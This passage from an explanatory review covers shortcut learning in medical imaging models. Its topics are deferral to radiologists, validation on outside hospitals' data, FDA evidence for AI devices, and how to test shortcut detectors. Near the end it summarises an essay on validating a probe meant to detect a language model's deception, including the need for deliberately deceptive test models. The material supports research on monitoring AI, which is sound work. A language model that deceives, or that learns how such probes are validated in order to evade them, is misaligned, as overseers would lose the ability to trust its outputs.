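Testing whether the model relied on the marker would also flag most cases. The model recognises 98% of diseased patients with a marker and 20% of those without. If edited images affect the model as natural ones do, erasing the marker should therefore change its answer for about 78% of the diseased patients who have one. The same calculation applies to the other groups, so the test would flag 780 of the 1,000 cases, and the model's answer is usually right in those cases.

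Deferring whenever the marker changes the answer takes a lot of the radiologist's time, but it could still be worthwhile if the marker's correlation with the class might not last. At a hospital where half of each class has a marker, the model alone would be right 59% of the time, and deferring the tenth of cases where it is least confident would raise that only to 61%. Deferring whenever the marker changes the answer would keep accuracy at about 90%, but the radiologist would do most of the work. Such a hospital might do better to replace the model.

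Deferring when a second model disagrees is more promising. The last row uses the lesion reader from the first section, which is right 90% of the time with or without a marker, and assumes that the two models err independently within each group. But faint lesions are probably hard for both models, so the models would sometimes agree on a wrong answer. The hospital would also need training data good enough to produce a model without the shortcut.

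Reviewing flags takes less time when the cue is rare. In the skin clinic from the previous section, where 2% of lesions have a bandage, reviewing all 669 flags at five minutes each would take about 56 hours. In that time, a doctor would see about 9 cancers that had been missed, or roughly one every six hours.

### Setting thresholds and testing the whole system

Few hospitals can review everything they would like to, so they have to choose thresholds within a budget. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use two thresholds. The system automatically rejects cases that score below the lower one, accepts those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. If $p$ is the probability of disease and the reviewer never errs, the expected number of errors that one review prevents is

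$$\Delta(p) = \min(p,\, 1-p).$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, so a hospital that wants the most correct answers should review the cases closest to 50%. Each extra review helps less as the number of reviews grows. In simulations with scores clustered near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases brought the F1 score to about 0.93, and further review added progressively less.

Muric and Minton assume that the scores are calibrated, but a shortcut breaks this assumption when the data change. Reviewing a marked image with a score of 0.95 appears to prevent 0.05 errors on average. If the marker no longer predicts disease, the true figure is 0.5, so the method underestimates the benefit of the review tenfold and assigns reviews to other images. They also applied the method to a company's record-matching system, where it gave an F1 score above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. But they had no correct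 labels for those pairs and calculated F1 from the model's own probabilities, so a system that relies on a shortcut could score equally well.

A better approach is to measure the person and the model together on labelled cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent has coverage $c$ and is right on a share $a$ of the cases it answers, while reviewers are right on a share $a_h$ of the rest, the reliability of the whole system is

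$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

With the figures from the worked example, this gives $0.9 \times 0.953 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.948$, as in the table.

Their procedure uses one set of cases to choose the threshold that sends the fewest cases to human review while meeting a reliability target, then tests that threshold on another set. The system passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its reliability is above the target. They tested 16 systems on 750 cases in which an agent had to answer a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much human time a system will need, because that also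 depends on how well its confidence identifies its mistakes.

The reviewers' success rate can be an assumption in this framework, so Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest rate at which the system would still pass. In the worked example, a target of 95% would require reviewers to be right on at least 92% of the deferred cases, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. The 92% applies only to the deferred cases, which may be harder than a reviewer's usual work.

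If the separate test set comes from the same archive, the system in the worked example could pass at 94% while getting most conflicting cases wrong. The framework allows an additional limit on serious failures, and a hospital that had labelled the marker could use it to cap errors on conflicting cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends reporting results by group and checking whether the confidence score depends on a spurious correlation. It also recommends documenting what happens to deferred cases, partly because an institution could use "uncertainty" as an excuse to avoid serving certain people.

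### What deferral does to the reviewer

So far, the reviewer's accuracy has been a fixed number. But the choice of which cases to defer can change it.

Deferral rules often send human reviewers an unbalanced set of cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three rules on chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training data. When the rules deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains more generally that a model's uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups it has seen little of. Shortcuts can have the opposite effect by making the model confidently wrong about a rare group, so that too few of that group's cases are deferred.

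Pesenti and colleagues tested how people respond to sets of images that mostly belong to one class. They asked 226 members of the public to each classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw 75 of each kind, another saw 135 smooth galaxies and 15 others, and a third saw 15 smooth galaxies and 135 others. Participants received no feedback and were not told the proportions.

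| Images | Balanced set | 90% smooth | 90% not smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 72% | 62% | 79% |
| Not smooth | About 78% | 86% | About 65% |

People did worse on whichever kind they saw most. These figures imply that participants called about 57% of the images smooth when 90% were, and about 39% when only 10% were. They seem to have kept their answers closer to an even split than the true proportions. In the one-sided sets, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were also more likely to be wrong. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen "B" several times in a row, but consider this explanation tentative.

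Experts might react differently. Studies of airport screening and mammography have found the opposite pattern, with people missing targets more often when they are rare. Radiologists expect most screening scans to be normal, so a long run of normal scans would not seem suspicious to them. Telling reviewers that the deferred set may be one-sided, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, takes little effort and is worth testing.

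Shortcut flags can produce very one-sided sets. In the worked example, 475 of the 500 images with a marker come from diseased patients, a more uneven split than in the galaxy experiment. If radiologists behaved like the galaxy participants, they would make more mistakes on the diseased majority, most of whom the model had classified correctly. If they behaved like airport screeners, they would tend to miss the 25 healthy patients the flag is meant to protect.

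Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over time and adjusts its deferrals, using feedback on recent decisions when available. On CheXpert X-rays, it raised the combined system's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837.

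That gain comes from a simulated radiologist. Mou and colleagues based the simulated pattern on a study of fatigue and amplified it to make differences between methods easier to see. They also tested the system with recorded answers from three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance. They have not tested the system with working clinicians.

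When the expert tires, such a system leaves more cases to the model. If the model relies on a shortcut, it will then give confident wrong answers in more of the cases where the shortcut conflicts with the correct answer. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight when the model is wrong, and they recommend that experts always be able to override it.

### Whether the reviewer shares the shortcut

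Deferral helps only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the model. A radiologist looking at a deferred X-ray sees the same marker, and may also have learned that it usually accompanies disease. Suppose the radiologist is still right on 90% of aligned cases but only 50% of conflicting ones. The monitor that catches 40 conflicting cases would still catch them, but the system would get only 44% of all conflicting cases right, instead of 76%.

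Reviewers could learn the shortcut from the deferred cases. If a hospital sends every marked image for review, a reviewer who always answers "diseased" will be right 95% of the time. Pesenti and colleagues describe a similar risk in airport screening: a screener who is sent many harmless pointed objects may start to dismiss them at a glance and let a dangerous one through. Their experiment did not test this, because the galaxies had no marker for reviewers to learn.

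Showing the model's answer could also pass the shortcut on to the reviewer. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which seeing the model's prediction anchored people's judgments. Withholding the prediction, as in the version of abstention that *Unequal Uncertainty* describes, should reduce this risk, but the reviewer can still see the marker. A hospital could cover an irrelevant marker before review. Covering a chest drain is harder to justify, because it gives the radiologist accurate information about the patient's treatment.

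There are also reasons to expect experts to resist some shortcuts. A radiologist knows why a drain is there, can look for the edge of the lung separately, and may have the patient's history. This kind of extra information makes deferral worthwhile in the analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues.

No published study appears to have tested deferral triggered by a shortcut flag with real experts. The galaxy experiment used members of the public and had no shortcut, and the drifting radiologist was simulated. A direct test would have radiologists read the same flagged X-rays with the marker visible or covered, and with or without the model's answer. If covering the marker improved their accuracy on conflicting cases, that would show they had been relying on the marker too.

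## Tests on outside data and in real use

External validation tests a model on data that were not used to develop it and that come from another place, another device or a later period. Planted shortcuts and blind tests mostly depend on cues that somebody chose, whereas data from another hospital contain whatever cues its routines produce, including ones nobody would think to plant. However, the shortcuts in outside data are not known in advance, so if a model does worse, the investigator still has to work out why.

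Data from a later period can be used in place of data from an outside site. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) developed a model with images from 9,860 patients and then applied it to images from 5,893 more recent patients.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) believed that their study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, was the first to check whether networks that read X-rays still work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table shows AUROC on patients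 whose X-rays were not used in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The main reason for the gap is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with no information about the lungs, scores 0.861 on the pooled data. A network could easily learn this rule, since one trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from either place.

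The same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested within single hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients. In Indiana, it scored about as well as it did within a single hospital, and better than either network trained on one source. Most of the drop from 0.931 therefore seems to come from an inflated starting score, not from a loss of ability to recognise pneumonia.

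Another experiment by Zech and colleagues suggests that the shortcut can also make a network perform worse on outside data. They assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the two rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The Indiana scores are uncertain because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but they fell whichever hospital had the higher rate.

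Metal tokens that show left and right helped to identify the hospital, but so did most of the image, so covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network could identify without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

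### The COVID-19 models

In 2020, researchers rushed to train models to recognise COVID-19 in chest images. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 studies and reviewed in detail the 61 that were relevant and well enough documented (62 in the published version). They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* reviewed 463 papers and identified 12 as mature.

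Of the 61 studies, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these accidentally used its own training images. This mistake was easy to make because people had merged public collections and released them under new names, so two apparently separate datasets could contain the same X-rays.

Sixteen of the studies took their comparison patients from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

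In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs to find out what such models had learned. The images with COVID-19 came from a public collection of 408 images, many cropped from scientific papers, and the images without it came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. On images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the model lost half its predictive performance. The researchers expected training on the Valencia images to work better, because patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But the model trained on those images also did well on data from its own source and badly on data from elsewhere.

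DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside data, so network size did not explain it. Some Valencia patients had tested positive without any visible sign of disease, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

They also tested the suspected cues directly by swapping the left-right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the second image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. This is strong evidence that the model used the markers, at least on those images. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible but less certain, because it assumes that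 shortcuts explain all of the lost half, and differences in image quality may also have contributed to the loss.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A model can do worse at a new site without having a shortcut. Suppose the lesion reader from the first section detects 95% of advanced disease and 70% of early disease. At its home hospital, where four fifths of diseased patients have advanced disease, it detects 90% of all cases. At a clinic where only one fifth have advanced disease, the same model detects 75%. The table compares the lesion reader with the marker reader at three new sites, each with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients.

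| New site | Marker reader | Lesion reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same use of markers, same mix of patients | 95% | 90% |
| Marker on half of each class, same mix of patients | 50% | 90% |
| Same use of markers, more early disease | 95% | 82.5% |

The second site is the only one where external validation reveals which model relies on the marker. The results at the third site are misleading, because the model with the shortcut keeps its accuracy while the other model loses some.

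Real shortcuts can be shared between sites in this way. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to rely on chest drains or signs of a portable scanner and still do well at other hospitals with the same medical practices. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside images as well as in images from the training source. If either is related to COVID-19 at both sites, shortcuts may also account for part of the accuracy on an external test.

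The choice of patients in a test can greatly change a model's score. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published COVID-19 designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. At a hospital in Leeds that had contributed no training data, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, about the same as on new images from the training hospitals. When they excluded Leeds patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the same best model's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.88.

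In Spain the ten designs scored between 0.59 and 0.71. Here too the cause is hard to isolate. In the British data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it, while in the Spanish data the positive test had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. The Spanish images had also been selected by hand and cropped.

Comparing the transferred model with one trained at the new site can help narrow down the causes of a performance drop. In the pneumonia study, the Mount Sinai network's AUROC fell by 0.085 at the NIH, from 0.802 to 0.717. But the NIH's own network scored only 0.750 there, so more than half of the drop probably occurred because the NIH images were harder to classify or less reliably labelled. The NIH network's AUROC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it ended up 0.107 below the local network's. Comparing only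 the drops would have suggested that the Mount Sinai network transferred less well. Comparison with a local model is also imperfect, since that model may rely on shortcuts of its own.

If the new site has recorded whether the suspected cue is present, measuring accuracy separately on images with and without it is a more direct test. Changing the cue in the site's images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, is even better.

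### How far deployed systems are tested

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of authorised AI medical devices. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, said there had been none for 218, and did not specify for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were identified as randomised trials. Results by sex were available for 28.7% of the 505 and results by age for 23.2%, so for most devices an outsider could not check performance by sex or age.

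*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 authorised devices. Sixty of the devices had been involved in 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 79 of the 182 came within a year of authorisation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Dive that for most such devices a clinical study is "not required, and so people don't do it".

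This does not prove that skipping validation leads to recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link in an analysis of 903 devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study available and 4.9% without one, with wide margins of error. Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware, which could account for part of the link between clinical studies and recalls.

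Recalls are also a poor measure of shortcuts. The official recall categories, such as "diagnostic or measurement errors", don't record whether a model relied on the wrong feature. A shortcut that works at most hospitals may also cause too few visible errors for anyone to report it.

The most demanding test of a device is whether patients do better when doctors use it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial and 12 to a published one. Three had a trial that measured benefit to patients, such as fewer deaths or serious complications. Nine of the 34 trials reported results by subgroup, including five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity.

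The true numbers may be higher, because the search could miss unregistered studies and manufacturers' unpublished tests. Even so, the share is very small, and such trials could detect problems that accuracy tests miss. For example, a model that identifies collapsed lungs by detecting chest drains may be accurate at every hospital in the country and still do little for patients.

Independent tests after deployment can reveal serious failures. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of a sepsis model made by the software company Epic and used in more than half of US hospitals. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These figures show that the model performed poorly, but they don't establish whether it relied on a shortcut.

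### What regulators ask for

Almost all of these devices (877 of the 903 that Windecker and colleagues examined) reached the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which doesn't require a new clinical trial. If the earlier device had little evidence behind it, the new one can also reach the market with little evidence. For novel devices and the highest-risk ones, manufacturers have to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

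According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the FDA recommends prospective trials in its guidance but doesn't require them, even for high-risk technologies. In 2023 the agency drafted new advice on when a 510(k) application needs clinical data, but Healthcare Dive reported in 2025 that the advice was still not final. In its own guidance, the World Health Organization asks for validation on representative external datasets, monitoring after release and transparent demographic reporting.

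Abulibdeh and colleagues sort existing rules into four areas: safe updating of models, transparency, common standards for clinical evaluation, and oversight after release. They find that none yet requires registered trials of patient outcomes across different sites and subgroups. As they describe the rules, none requires a test specifically for shortcuts either. FDA researchers helped develop the G-AUDIT dataset audit, but that doesn't mean the agency requires manufacturers to run such an audit.

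Results broken down by age and sex would reveal some shortcuts but not others. A model that relies on chest drains could be equally accurate for men and women, and for young and old, yet perform poorly in every group on patients without a drain. To catch such shortcuts, a regulator would also have to ask for results by treatment, scanner and department.

### The same standard for detection tools

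A program that claims to find shortcuts is itself a diagnostic test, so it is reasonable to ask of it what we ask of a medical model. An independent test would meet six conditions:

- The developers did not use the test's shortcuts when they designed or tuned the tool.
- A team other than the developers runs the test.
- The test includes clean models, so that the team can count false alarms.
- Some of the models and data come from sites that played no part in the tool's development.
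- The team fixes every threshold and setting before it sees the test results.
- The team measures what people decide with the tool's help, compared with what they decide without it.

Choosing a detector's thresholds after seeing the test results can greatly inflate its score. Suppose a detector guesses at random which of 20 models have a shortcut, and half of them do. It will average 50% accuracy. But if its developers try ten unrelated settings on these models and report the best result, they can expect a score of about 67%. Roberts and colleagues found that most of the COVID-19 studies reported sensitivity and specificity without stating the threshold used, and they recommended choosing the threshold on development data.

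Testing a detector on data from outside sites matters because the detector can learn shortcuts too. In the knee X-rays that Kuhn and colleagues used, all the letter markers came from one source, so their patch detector may have learned that style of lettering. Roberts and colleagues also warn that a whole field can overfit to a public dataset when everyone competes on it, even if each team is careful. This is a serious risk for detectors because so many tests of them use Waterbirds and CelebA.

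The sample size of such a test is the number of models, not the number of images. A team that runs a detector on 100,000 X-rays but only one network has tested a single case. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the team would need dozens of clean networks, preferably trained by different hospitals.

The table shows how five tests described earlier meet four of the conditions.

| Tool and tester | Shortcuts new to the tool | Separate team | Clean models | People used the tool |
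|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino and Spotlight, tested by Plumb and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but with a rival tool | No | No |
| Heatmaps, tested by Adebayo and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Mahalanobis detector, tested by Johnston and colleagues | Yes | In part | Clean inputs only | No |
| Gradient detector for time series, tested by its developers | Developers chose them | No | Yes | No |
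| Patch clustering, tested by Kuhn and colleagues | Developers chose them | No | No | Only to choose from a list |

None of the five tested a detector on models from a second hospital, so none meets all six conditions. Thresholds are harder to compare because some of the tests report AUROC, which needs no threshold.

Many tools are supported only by their developers' own results. For example, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, use prediction depth, roughly how early in a network the final answer becomes settled, to find the layers of a medical network in which a shortcut appears. They report that the method works across several shortcuts, network designs and datasets. That breadth is useful, but the method could still work less well on shortcuts chosen by an outside team.

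Some evidence supports this expectation. The heatmap study comes closest to meeting the conditions, and its results were among the least favourable. The Mahalanobis detector and PlaneSpot also did worse in later tests than in the original ones. These are only three cases, and a team with a rival tool may choose test conditions that favour its own. Still, they suggest that a developer's score is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a hospital would get.

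### Whether understanding the mechanism would help

Most detectors work without a detailed account of how the network reaches its answers. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, an online essay, argues that such tools move the work of understanding the model to validation. Its example is a probe meant to detect deception by a language model. Training the probe takes only a few examples, but testing it requires cases in which the model is known to be deceptive, and an answer that looks deceptive may be an honest mistake. If the testers instruct the model to deceive, the probe may react to the instruction instead of the deception. If they train a model to deceive, they have to show that it does so for the intended reason, and they also need comparable harmless models to establish the probe's normal scores.

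Much of this applies to planted shortcuts too, since experimenters have to confirm that the network uses them and find comparable clean networks.

The main reply is that behaviour can often provide the missing labels. The essay concedes that extensive behavioural tests may be good enough, and that probes are reasonable for tasks where people can judge the output directly. Shortcuts are usually easier to identify from behaviour than deception is. If swapping a marker reverses the diagnosis, and swapping other patches of the same size does not, the network used the marker, whatever happened inside it. The reply is weaker for attributes such as age, which nobody can edit in isolation.

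Understanding a network probably wouldn't remove the need for tests either. The network in the pneumonia study had almost seven million adjustable numbers, and any explanation of how they work together could be wrong. After Marks and colleagues identified the gender features in their biography classifier, they still needed balanced data to show that removing those features had worked. Similarly, a new drug needs trial evidence of safety and effectiveness even if researchers believe they know how it works.

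DeGrave and colleagues instead conclude that hospitals should use a model only if its predictions come with explanations, because an external test can miss a shortcut that both sites share. Their study supports this, since they used heatmaps to find the markers and shoulders that they then tested. But heatmaps don't explain the mechanism, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that they can mislead.

Knowing why a detector works would be most useful for cases that the tests did not cover. Validation provides evidence only about the kinds of model and shortcut tested, so a hospital that buys a new type of network has to validate the detector again. If researchers knew why the detector worked, they could tell the hospital which changes to the network would stop it working and therefore when a new test was necessary.
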